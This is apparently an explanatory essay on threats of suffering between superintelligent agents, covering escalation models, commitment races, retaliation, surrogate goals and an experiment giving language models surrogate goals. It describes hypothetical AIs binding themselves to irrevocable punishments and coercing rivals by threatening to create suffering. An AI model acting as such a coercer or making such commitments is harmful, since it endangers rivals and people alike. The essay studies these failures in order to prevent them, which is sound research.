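A long execution leaves time for the coercer to cancel it, the target to make concessions to end it, or someone to destroy the machinery. If the combined chance of these is the same every year, the expected duration in years is one divided by that chance. An execution with a 1% chance of ending each year lasts a century on average, and one that lasts a million years on average must have a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year.

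The coercer can't cancel an irrevocable execution, even if offered something in return, though someone might still stop it by force. The coercer also can't correct a mistake, which is the fault Kahn found in the doomsday machine. Automation may make such an execution possible, but the execution would keep using the coercer's resources even after the target gave in, as Alice's commitment without an escape clause would.

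Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, argues that AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. An AGI doesn't age, and people could keep the original version to check that later ones hadn't drifted from its goals. Two countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it. The essay is about constitutions and treaties, but if they could last indefinitely, a commitment to carry out a threat might too.

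MacAskill also thinks that a short hold on power can turn into a very long one. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each. It would then have about a one in six chance of lasting 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. If it instead had a constant 1% chance of losing power each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than one in 20,000.

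This works for a government because it wants to stay in power and uses each period to prepare for the next. A coercer usually has no such wish to keep carrying out a threat. As its abilities grow, it would be more likely to look for a way out of the commitment, unless it had also changed its own goals to stop wanting one. Indefinite treaties could also support the sceptic's case. MacAskill expects both sides to want some of them because they prevent the losses of conflict. Rivals could use one to rule out executed threats before either had made any threats.

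If the execution can't be called off, only force can end it. The advantage of defence over attack, which makes the target's resources hard to take, also makes the coercer hard to stop. The coercer can create suffering within its own territory, so anyone trying to stop it has to attack that territory.

Distance also delays any rescue. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If a rival began carrying out a threat there without warning, people in our galaxy would see it 2.5 million years later, and anything they sent would take at least as long again to arrive. In those five million years, one trillionth of a Sun-like star's output could sustain more than ten million times as many years of suffering as humans have lived in total. Rivals within the solar system, by contrast, could see each other's actions within hours.

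Defence may not have the advantage. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman said he didn't know whether attackers would find it worthwhile to conquer other stars. Distance and the speed of light mean that an attack takes a lot of resources, but a star provides energy for billions of years. If an attacker used a thousand years of one star's output to capture a similar star and held it for a billion years, it would gain a million times the energy it used. A target that also wanted to stop the suffering would have even more reason to attack.

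Shulman points out that stars release their energy slowly and that fusion is extremely difficult anywhere else. Unless a coercer finds a way to extract the energy faster, it can't carry out in a thousand years a threat that would otherwise take a billion. If carrying out the threat takes long enough, even distant rescuers would have time to intervene. Millidge expects that a war between galaxies would be visible to the rest of the universe and might provoke others to step in, though only over millions of years. A threat carried out inside the coercer's own territory might be harder to notice.

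The coercer's machinery would be easiest to destroy early on. Millidge thinks that a young civilisation, or one that keeps its infrastructure close to stars, would be highly vulnerable to a surprise attack because an enemy can predict where the stars will be. A mature civilisation can protect itself by spreading out and moving unpredictably, but this makes it less efficient. A coercer that expected a rescue attempt would therefore have to choose between efficient machinery and machinery that is likely to survive.

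## Can a small threat grow into a large one?

A coercer could begin with a threat that would take a tiny share of its resources to carry out, then increase it each time the target refuses. The target might respond with threats of its own, and other coercers might join in. The resulting harm could then exceed what the sceptic expects, even if the sceptic is right about the size of the opening threat.

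### Doubling after every refusal

Suppose a coercer first threatens to spend one millionth of its endowment and doubles the amount after each refusal. After *n* refusals, the threat is 2^n millionths of the endowment. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, the threat exceeds the whole endowment after the twentieth refusal. If the coercer also carries out each threat before doubling it, it runs out at the twentieth refusal too, because the first nineteen executions use 52% of its endowment and the twentieth would take another 52%. Starting at one trillionth would only delay this until the fortieth refusal.

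But a coercer that is free to stop, like Alice with her $100 steps, would quit before that. Suppose it demands half of an equal rival's endowment, and each step has a 20% chance of making the rival give in. Each step is then worth at most 10% of an endowment. The seventeenth step uses 6.6% of an endowment and the eighteenth would use 13.1%, so the coercer stops after the seventeenth, having used about 13% in total. If it had demanded only a thousandth of the rival's endowment, it would have stopped after eight steps, having used less than 0.03%.

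The target has reason to stop too. At a threat ratio of 20, the sixteenth step would do it harm equal to 66% of an endowment, which is more than the 50% the coercer wants. A target that looked only one step ahead would give in at that point, but the first fifteen steps would already have done it about as much harm. A target that saw the whole schedule would do better to give in at the start, unless it expected the coercer to back down. When both sides know the schedule and the coercer has bound itself to follow it, the doubling threat is a single large threat carried out in stages, because the coercer commits its entire endowment on the first day even though it uses only a millionth of it then.

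### Holding out for the other side to quit

Escalation is harder to avoid when each side hopes that the other will give up first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith first modelled it to explain fights between animals. Two sides compete for a prize worth *V*, and each loses *c* per unit of time until one quits and the other takes the prize. In the case of a threat, the prize is what Alice, the coercer, demands from Bob, and he keeps it if she quits first.

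Suppose the two sides are equal and follow the same strategy. Neither can be sure when the other will quit. If holding out a moment longer were clearly worthwhile, nobody would ever quit, and if it clearly weren't, both would quit at once. So each must be indifferent. Holding out for a short time Δ costs *c*Δ. If the opponent quits at a rate of *h* per unit of time, holding out wins the prize with probability *h*Δ. Indifference therefore requires

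*h*Δ × *V* = *c*Δ, or *h* = *c*/*V*

Either side can end the contest, so it ends at a rate of 2*c*/*V* and lasts *V*/(2*c*) on average. In that time each side spends

*c* × *V*/(2*c*) = *V*/2

The chance that the contest is still going at time *T* is e^(−2*cT*/*V*). Each side has spent *V* when *T* = *V*/*c*, so both spend more than the prize is worth with probability e^(−2), or about 13.5%. Neither side gains anything on average, since each has an even chance of winning *V* and spends an average of half of *V*.

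Spending has no upper limit in this model, but very long contests are rare. The chance that each side spends more than twice the prize is 1.8%, and the chance that each spends more than five times the prize is about one in 22,000. A contest over one millionth of an endowment would therefore almost never use up even a thousandth of one. A large demand can use up a large share without runaway escalation, since two rivals fighting over half an endowment would each spend a quarter of an endowment on average.

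Executing a threat usually hurts the target more than the coercer. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from Bob, and each minute of execution costs her $1 and him $20. In one equilibrium, each side quits at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between continuing and quitting, which is 1/1,000 per minute for Bob and 20/1,000 for Alice. On average, the contest lasts 48 minutes and execution costs Alice $48 and Bob $952. Alice wins only one time in 21. It seems odd that the side with less to lose should give up sooner. In other equilibria, one side quits immediately because it is certain that the other won't, and Bob might well do this if he expected Alice to outlast him. In all these equilibria, Bob's average loss from execution is smaller than the amount in dispute, however high the threat ratio.

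People seem to fight even less than this. In *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008), pairs of participants competed for a prize, each knowing their own cost per second but not their opponent's. They gave up earlier than the theory predicts, particularly when they could watch their costs mount. In a different contest, where both participants paid their full bids whether they won or lost, they bid too much. The paper lists five earlier experiments on this second kind of contest, and four had the same result. A coercer that can stop as soon as the target gives in is in a war of attrition, like participants in the first contest. One that has irrevocably set aside a fixed amount for harming the target is closer to the bidders in the second.

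### Paying more than a dollar for a dollar

The best-known model of people paying too much is an auction that the economist Martin Shubik described in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). The highest bidder gets a dollar, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Someone who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents if a bid of $1.05 wins. The rival can reason the same way, so the bidding may continue well past a dollar. Shubik recommended playing the game at parties, where people are less inclined to calculate. He found that the two bidders often paid a total of three to five dollars, according to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011).

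Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2016), in *The Dollar Auction Game*, ran a version of the dollar auction in a laboratory with a prize of 10 units, worth one euro. Participants played ten rounds against the same opponent, either alone or in teams of two. The winner bid more than the prize in 26 of the 80 auctions between individuals and 18 of the 80 between teams. In the worst case, one person bid 60 units and the other 59. The same pair bid 45 and 44 in the next round, then stopped below 2 in the one after. They bid slightly more than the prize in two later rounds and finished the last round at 0.2 and 0.1.

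Experience therefore helped, but not reliably. Morone and colleagues also recount classroom auctions run by J. Keith Murnighan, who once sold a $20 bill for $54 and reported another that went for $2,000. A coercer that overbid a hundredfold would use up its whole endowment if it had demanded 1% of that endowment, but only a ten-billionth if it had demanded a trillionth.

But Shubik's bidders were human, and a sceptic would expect a superintelligence to see the trap. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, showed that rational bidders can avoid it. If each has $2.50 and bids rise in five-cent steps, the first bidder should offer 60 cents and the other should not bid.

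One can see why by working backwards. A bid of $2.50 wins, because the opponent can't beat it. Someone who has bid $1.55 would gain by raising to $2.50, since this costs another 95 cents and wins a dollar. A bid of $1.55 is therefore as good as a winning one. In the same way, someone who has bid 60 cents would gain by raising to $1.55. The second bidder would have to bid at least $1.55 for a dollar to make the first drop out, and so does better not to bid at all.

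This solution is sensitive to the bidders' exact budgets. The same reasoning would give an opening bid of 95 cents if each bidder had $2.85, but 5 cents if each had $2.90. Rivals who were even slightly wrong about each other's resources could disagree about who had already won. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Niescieruk and colleagues, 2015) cites a result by Gabrielle Demange that if the bidders are uncertain of each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. It also cites Wolfgang Leininger, who found equilibria with escalation when bidders choose partly at random.

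Waniek and colleagues study what happens when one bidder is spiteful and the other doesn't suspect it. If each bidder has $2.50, one who cares only about the opponent's losses would answer the opponent's 60-cent bid with 65 cents. The opponent, following O'Neill's strategy, would raise to $1.55 and expect to win. The spiteful bidder would then bid the full $2.50, and the opponent would lose $1.55 and get nothing. Bidders behave like this only if they care about the opponent's loss at least as much as their own profit. With weaker spite, a bidder either passes or makes a single raise that ends the auction.

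### More than one coercer

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers a "threat auction", in which several coercers threaten the same target, each with a larger threat than the last. The target couldn't satisfy all of them, so some would be more likely to carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that threat auctions would work well for the coercers. The more coercers there are, the more the target would lose by giving in, which makes refusal more attractive. The target also has more reason to build a reputation for refusing, as in Armstrong's case of many coercers facing one target.

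His argument is strongest when the threats overlap. Suppose ten people each have a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000, and each demands $1,000. Paying nine of them is useless if the tenth presses the button, and paying all ten leaves him with nothing, so he might as well refuse. But if each of ten coercers threatens to create a separate group of suffering minds, paying one of them protects that group whatever the other nine do. A target that cares about every sufferer then has reason to pay as many coercers as it can afford, and the coercers have reason to compete for its money.

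Suppose Bob can pay only one of *n* coercers, and he pays whoever makes the biggest threat. They keep outbidding each other until they all threaten the same amount and each has an equal chance of being the one he pays. Each wins the demand *d* with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise spends *x* on execution. A coercer breaks even when

*d*/*n* = *x*(*n* − 1)/*n*, or *x* = *d*/(*n* − 1)

Five coercers demanding $1,000 would each commit up to $250. One would get paid, and the other four would spend a total of $1,000. Adding more coercers makes each threat smaller but leaves the total at $1,000. Outbidding therefore makes it almost certain that some threat will be executed, but coercers who think ahead won't spend more in total than the demand.

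Rivals may do worse if they can keep raising their threats after they have started spending resources on them. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, found equilibria in which three bidders keep escalating. The third-place bidder tries to catch up until the gap is too wide to be worth closing. The second-place bidder then pauses, which gives the third a better chance of taking the lead and keeps the contest going.

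### When the target can hit back

A target that can retaliate makes threats less attractive, but makes the outcome worse if the coercer carries one out. In Baumann's example, Bob gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, her button in effect destroys those amounts too.

| | Bob can't retaliate | Bob is certain to retaliate |
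|---|---|---|
| Alice's loss if she executes | $500 | $2,500 |
| Bob's loss if she executes | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Threat ratio | 20 | 4.4 |
| Gain ratio for a demand of $1,000 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Combined loss | $10,500 | $13,500 |

Alice now stands to lose two and a half times what she hopes to gain, so she would probably leave Bob alone. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann gives the Cold War as a real example. It would have made little sense for either superpower to demand money from the other under threat of nuclear attack, because the other could have destroyed it in return.

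But if deterrence fails, both harms occur. Alice can also bring her gain ratio back above 1 by demanding more than $2,500. Retaliation may therefore stop small demands but not large ones, which need larger threats to back them up. Bob also has the same reason as Alice to enlarge his threat. In Nash's theory, his button moves the bargain $500 in his favour, because it would hurt Alice by $1,000 more than it would hurt him. If Alice and Bob can both keep adding threats that would hurt the other more than themselves, they will. Baumann warns that other parties may be unable to tell preparations for retaliation from preparations for extortion, and that a willingness to retaliate may lead to escalation.

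Bob also has to convince Alice that he would spend $1,000 on revenge. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, but an AI system might not share that psychology. Retaliation also wouldn't necessarily add suffering. If the coercer is indifferent to suffering, the target has to retaliate by destroying something the coercer does value.

A coalition can deter a coercer that a single target can't. If Bob and four friends each had a button like his and all pressed them, Alice would lose everything she owns. Most countries do something similar by making extortion a crime. Baumann suggests that a target might benefit from splitting itself up. If Bob became ten people with $1,000 each, and all ten punished anyone who threatened one of them, Alice would have far less to gain from each threat and just as much to lose. But if the ten failed to coordinate, she could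 threaten them one at a time without fear of punishment.

Coordination is difficult because the members of a coalition lose something by punishing a coercer, so each would rather leave it to the others. If two rivals divide everything between them, neither has anyone to form a coalition with. A coalition can also spread the damage to its members. Bob's four friends, for example, would each lose $1,000 by keeping their promise, though the quarrel began with a demand for $1,000 from somebody else.

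### Racing to commit first

So far, each side has been able to see what the other is doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), describes what can go wrong when they can't. He argues that an agent that chooses its actions entirely by their expected consequences will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters more. So whoever commits first has a great advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins, provided the other driver sees this and can still steer.

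An agent commits "first" if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. Each therefore has an incentive to commit before it has thought much or found out much about the other. If both do so, they may both end up unable to back down.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AGIs that each decide, early on, to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One counts any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Many years later they meet, discover that they disagree about which demands are fair, and end up in all-out war.

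This is the clearest way for a small dispute to produce a huge executed threat. The two formulas might differ by only a few per cent of whatever the AGIs are dividing, but each AGI chose its punishment before it knew how small the disagreement would be, so no gradual escalation is needed. A coalition against coercers could have the same problem if another coalition defined coercion differently, since each might see the other's punishments as coercion it had committed to punish.

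*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a simpler case. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. Their claims overlap by only 20% of the resource, but the damage depends on what they have bound their successors to do when claims conflict.

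Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that an AGI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, that others would believe this commitment more readily than a human's, and that concern for reputation might restrain the AGI less. He doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and says he isn't certain the problem is big.

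### Would capable agents see it coming?

The sceptic's best reply is that a superintelligence could certainly foresee these outcomes, so it would cap its commitments or make them conditional on what the other side had done. Kokotajlo answers a similar objection by pointing out that the agents would be better off as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less.

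A small model shows what foresight can achieve when both sides choose at the same time. Two equal rivals share a resource. Without seeing the other's choice, each decides whether to commit to demanding an extra amount *V*. If only one commits, it gains *V* and the other loses *V*. If both commit, they carry out their threats and each loses *H*, which is larger than *V*. If the other commits with probability *q*, committing is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qH* on average, and not committing is worth −*qV*. These are equal when

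*q* = *V*/*H*

If each side would lose ten times the amount in dispute in a clash, each commits 10% of the time and they clash 1% of the time. If each would lose a hundred times the amount, each commits 1% of the time and they clash once in 10,000. Foreseeing larger losses therefore makes a clash less likely, but doesn't reduce the damage if one happens.

In this model, a cap on *H* would leave both sides worse off. Each side's average loss is *qV*, or *V*²/*H*. This loss falls as *H* grows, because fear of a clash discourages both sides from making demands. A cap that lowered *H* from 100*V* to 10*V* would raise the average loss from 1% of *V* to 10%.

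This changes if there is also a small chance *e* that both sides commit by accident, whatever the danger. The average loss is then about *V*²/*H* + *eH*, which is lowest when *H* = *V*/√*e*. The best cap is a hundred times the amount in dispute if accidents happen once in 10,000 encounters, and ten times if they happen once in a hundred. The sceptic is right that sensible agents would cap their commitments, but the cap may be far above the stakes unless accidents are common.

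Conditional commitments have a similar weakness. Each AI in the 60% example could promise to drop its demand if it found the other had made an incompatible one. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda points out, a rival could exploit this promise by making a high demand, so each AI might refuse to make the promise, just as Alice might refuse to include an escape clause.

The agenda proposes leaving the demands alone and making conflict less destructive, using the safe Pareto improvements that Clifton also discusses. One version is a renegotiation program, which acts exactly as the agent originally intended unless the negotiation ends in conflict. If it does, and the other side is running such a program too, both programs propose a less harmful outcome and accept it if their proposals match. For example, two agents whose demands clashed might still fight for control, but without the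 doomsday device that one of them had planned to use.

This could help the sceptic a great deal. Under conditions that DiGiovanni and colleagues set out in 2024, one arrangement of this kind leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. According to the agenda, advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but this isn't overwhelmingly likely, because an AI or its developers might mistakenly rule them out beforehand. It also notes that agents might demand more once conflict became less damaging, and that rivals who expected this would refuse to take part.

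The question remains unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that a superintelligence could escape a commitment race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The more modest claim that remained was that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

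Commitments could also stay open to revision. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that commit before they have thought of some important possibility. In its version of Chicken, one driver can predict the other perfectly. The second driver loses 10 in a crash and 1 by swerving. She commits never to swerve, because the predictor will foresee this and get out of her way. But a few drivers never swerve, whatever they predict. If the chance that she is facing one of them is above 10%, she does better to swerve when the other car keeps coming.

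Suppose she hadn't thought of reckless drivers when she made her commitment, and thinks of them only when she sees the car still heading towards her. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new idea and may crash, whereas if she is open-minded, she asks what she would have committed to at the start had she thought of it, and acts on the answer. But an ordinary predictor can exploit her open-mindedness by driving straight at her, which makes her think of reckless drivers and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can be both the best by the agent's current understanding and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they would rather accept some exploitation.

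A coercer that has committed to doubling its threat after every refusal could be in the same position. It may not have considered that some targets never yield. If it were open-minded, the refusals might make it realize this, and it could stop while the threat was still small. But an ordinary target that knew this would keep refusing until the coercer reconsidered. Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded for such reasons, for instance because others can simulate a fixed policy more easily and so take it more seriously.

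## Would the harm a coercer pays for be suffering?

Thrift, reputation and commitment all affect how many resources a coercer devotes to carrying out a threat, but the kind of harm it threatens depends on the target. A coercer that wants a concession will threaten whatever harm influences its target most per unit of resources used, and some targets don't mind suffering at all.

Suppose Alice can use her money either to destroy a target's property or to create suffering minds. One target wants only resources. Another also hates suffering, and would pay $1,000 to prevent what Alice can create for a dollar. (The figures are illustrative.)

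| | Target that wants only resources | Target that also cares about minds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the target per $1 spent destroying its property | $20 | $20 |
| Harm to the target per $1 spent creating suffering | $0 | $1,000 |
| What Alice threatens | Destruction | Suffering |
| What happens if she executes | The target loses property | Minds suffer |

Against a target that wants only resources, creating suffering would waste Alice's money. Even if she spent her whole endowment on carrying out her threat, she wouldn't have to cause any suffering, though she might hurt beings who happened to live on the property she attacked. If the target cares about minds, Alice could threaten either to create suffering or to destroy property. She will choose suffering if the target would pay more than $20 to prevent the amount she can create with a dollar. If it would pay only $5, she would threaten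 its property instead, even though it cares about minds.

Between rivals on a cosmic scale, destruction may be harder than assumed in the table. If defence has the advantage, as Millidge expects in a war between galaxies, destroying a dollar's worth of a distant rival's property may cost Alice more than a dollar. She may then have no threat worth making against a rival that wants only resources. She could refuse to trade, but refusing isn't extortion, because it leaves the rival no worse off than if she had never approached it. Defences don't protect a compassionate rival in the same way, because Alice can create suffering in her own territory.

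This limit helps the sceptic a great deal if most superintelligences are indifferent to suffering, because threats between them could then be enormous without making anyone suffer, but it doesn't help if the target is compassionate.

### Does hating suffering invite it?

In the 2017 discussion of s-risks, Christiano thought that almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering. He therefore asked whether someone who cares only about reducing suffering should want more such civilisations to reach maturity. It wasn't clear to him that the civilisation our descendants would build after careful reflection would be better, by that person's standard, than a random one.

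Wei Dai, another participant, found it just as plausible that civilisations that hate suffering reduce the total, for example because they might stop suffering that began elsewhere in the universe. He preferred to keep civilisation going until somebody could answer the question properly. A well-designed AI could take its time considering it and, if the answer was bad, decide against turning us into such a civilisation. Christiano agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but he didn't think the argument worked for someone committed to a suffering-focused view.

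Neither gave numbers, and the answer depends on how often coercers execute threats and how large the threats are. In the earlier example, a civilisation uses 0.01% of its resources on programs that happen to contain suffering. If a compassionate civilisation controls half of all resources and runs no such programs, it prevents the suffering that 0.005% of all resources would have produced. But its compassion might also expose it to a threat that would use 1% of all resources if executed. The expected harm from that threat exceeds the benefit if the chance of execution is above 0.5%, or above a lower figure if deliberate suffering is more intense.

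### Would ordinary threats work better?

One online post argues that threatening to create simulated suffering is a poor way to coerce anyone. If somebody told the president of the United States that 10^50 simulated beings would suffer unless he obeyed, he would think the person was mad and ignore the threat. A threat to one identifiable American would move him more. The post adds that even a philosopher who takes simulated minds seriously has a family, a career and a body, which anyone willing to torture simulated beings would also be willing to threaten.

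The post defends open discussion of such threats, and all its examples involve human targets. An AI system has no family or career. It might be able to verify that the simulated minds exist, and if its makers gave it impartial concern for all minds, a threat to a trillion strangers could influence it far more than a threat to one person it knows. The principle that a coercer uses whatever works best for the resources required applies to any target, but with a superintelligent target it may favour creating suffering.

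The post's conclusion carries over better if the target acts for people who care little about simulated minds and has adopted their priorities. A coercer would then threaten those people directly, which could still mean suffering, but only about eight billion people are alive today. If all of them suffered for 70 years, that would be 560 billion years, or about 7% of humanity's total so far, assuming everyone ever born also lived for 70 years. The true proportion is higher because most people in the past died much younger, but it is still well below 100%. To go far beyond this, the coercer would have to wait for the population to grow, prolong people's lives or copy them. Threatening copies would work only if the target cared about simulated minds.

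### A goal that exists to be threatened

If the target's values determine what a coercer threatens, the target may be able to steer threats towards something harmless. Baumann proposes doing this with a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that coercers will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. His example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Suppose Bob has an AI that hates suffering and bargains on his behalf. The idea would work as follows.

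1. Bob gives the AI the additional goal of preventing such spheres.
2. He makes it care about a sphere as much as it cares about the suffering Alice could create at the same cost.
3. Alice learns of the new goal. She can now threaten to make a sphere, and the AI will be as likely to give in as if she had threatened suffering.
4. If the AI gives in, she gets what she demanded. If it refuses and she executes the threat, the world contains one more platinum sphere and nobody suffers.

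Bob still loses resources to extortion as often as before. The surrogate goal only changes what happens after he refuses. Alice still spends as large a share of her resources on executing the threat, but this causes no suffering, even if she spends half her endowment.

A coercer that wants a bigger threat might threaten suffering as well as the sphere. Baumann therefore suggests making the AI care about the sphere's size, with no upper limit, so that the coercer can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger one. He also wants the surrogate goal not to change the AI's other behaviour. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur naturally, so the AI would rarely have to act on them. The AI could also object only to spheres made to carry out threats, but it would then have to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which he thinks is quite difficult.

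The plan depends on Alice being no worse off. If Bob made his AI refuse every threat, coercers would lose out and might punish him to deter others from doing the same. Baumann points out that they would aim the punishment at what Bob really cares about. But a surrogate goal that made threats more profitable would attract more of them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which the surrogate threat is slightly cheaper for the coercer. Suppose Bob's AI is as likely to give in when Alice threatens to burn $99 of her own money as when she threatens to spend $100 on hurting Bob. Alice then prefers to threaten burning the money, because she saves a dollar whenever she has to follow through. But if she gets 80 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar she spends on hurting Bob, spending $100 that way has a net cost to her of only $20. Bob's AI would then have to take a threat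 to burn $20 as seriously as the threat to spend $100 on hurting him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that an agent wouldn't keep a surrogate goal. Once it cared about platinum spheres, it would have a reason to protect them from threats by adopting another surrogate goal, or to delete the first so that nobody could use it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, though he isn't sure how to build this in. An updateless agent might not need to change its goals, because it will take threats about spheres seriously if that is the best policy for its original goals.

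### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether AI systems can behave in this way by trying to give language models the goal of preventing coercers from burning their own money. GPT-4 generated 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend a certain sum on spreading rumours about him in the default version, and to burn the same sum in the surrogate version. The researchers also wrote a pointless threat for each scenario, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

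A model was meant to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had given in to the default threat before it had a surrogate goal. The researchers estimated these rates by sampling 20 answers per scenario. They first had to write a long prompt to make the models' ordinary behaviour usable for the test. Without it, some models tended never to give in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to default ones.

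Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model further on examples in which it answered surrogate threats as it would have answered default ones.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding default threat and answer the translation.
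- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

Fine-tuning matched the default behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. An advantage of the three-step method is that the model never sees the surrogate threat when it decides whether to give in, so it can't reason that burning the money would do its user no harm. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had answers.

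The researchers also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A surrogate goal that works as intended should not change how the model acts in these scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5% when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when it didn't, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some standard capability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not affect the similarly capable GPT-4.

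These results show that fairly simple methods can produce the behaviour that a surrogate goal requires, at least in older, less capable models. But the experiment had no coercer and each scenario fixed the threat in advance, so it did not test whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. A superintelligent rival might doubt a goal that exists only in a prompt, because the model's owner could delete the prompt at any time.

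The scenarios were also much simpler than a dispute between superintelligences would be. Every default threat had an obvious harmless counterpart at the same cost, and the models could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a harder case, where the target of a negative advertising campaign can respond with positive advertisements. It is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be. They suggest that future experiments could directly measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

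### When would a coercer still threaten suffering?

Alice has to believe that Bob's AI cares about the surrogate. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that this is difficult because observers learn what an agent values mainly by watching what it does. An AI that constantly works to reduce suffering clearly cares about suffering, but a good surrogate goal rarely affects ordinary behaviour, so observers see little evidence of it. The AI could use resources to prevent platinum spheres and so show that it cares about them, but that would be wasteful. A better solution would be to build AI systems whose goals rivals can inspect.

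If Alice isn't convinced, she threatens suffering, as she would have anyway. Bob loses little by trying, because his AI still responds to such threats as it did before.

Even a believable surrogate goal fails if Alice has some private reason to prefer the original threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a case where Alice knows how much she would lose by executing each threat, including through damage to her reputation and the reactions of third parties, but Bob doesn't. Alice threatens whichever goal she would lose less by harming. Bob can choose a surrogate that she would probably lose less by harming, but this strengthens her bargaining position. Under Nash's bargaining solution, if her threat is fully credible, she gains half of the amount by which the surrogate reduces her loss from executing it.

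In Baumann's example, both costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results of his formulas for a fully credible threat. The discount is how much lower the surrogate threat's cost is on average.

| Discount | Chance that Alice threatens the surrogate goal | Bob's average loss in bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
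| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Bob therefore can't have both a high chance of deflecting the threat and a negligible loss in bargaining. Baumann concludes that a surrogate goal may sometimes not be worth adopting, but could still be worthwhile if the executed threat would be very bad. Suppose the suffering would be a loss of 1,000 to Bob, and there is a 1% chance that Alice would carry out the threat. His average loss from execution is then 10. A discount of 2 reduces this loss by 9.2, but he loses about 1 in bargaining.

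To reduce the chance of failure to one in a million, Bob would need a discount of about 6.7, which would cost him about 3.4. That is a small loss compared with an astronomical amount of suffering, but the calculation assumes that differences in cost are normally distributed, which makes extreme differences very rare. If coercers with strong private reasons to prefer suffering are more common than this assumption implies, Bob would need a much larger discount.

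Another difficulty is that a coercer may prefer to threaten suffering if several targets hate it, because one threat can put pressure on all of them. Baumann gives the example of a woman whose relatives also want her to stay alive. A threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against her surrogate goal puts pressure only on her. Similarly, if ten civilisations hate suffering, Alice can threaten them all at once by threatening to create it. If each has a different surrogate goal, she may have to spend resources on carrying out ten separate threats to have the same effect.

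The ten could all adopt the same surrogate goal, but if their original goals overlap only partly, some would then face threats that would otherwise have been aimed at others. Baumann would like similar original goals to have similar surrogates, so that a threat affects the same targets as before. He can't see how agents would coordinate on this, since the choice of surrogate is arbitrary and each might gain by picking a different one.

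### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* illustrates the idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament appoints a commission of experts to decide whether to claim it. Having an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. If both then send their armies to claim the desert, a devastating war follows. The parliaments can't tell how likely such a war is.

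The parliaments can still improve the outcome by instructing their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war. Each commission then faces the same choice as before, except that claiming the desert no longer involves sending an army. If both would have sent armies to claim it, both now claim it without armies, and there is no war. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones, since an armed country could otherwise take advantage of an unarmed one.

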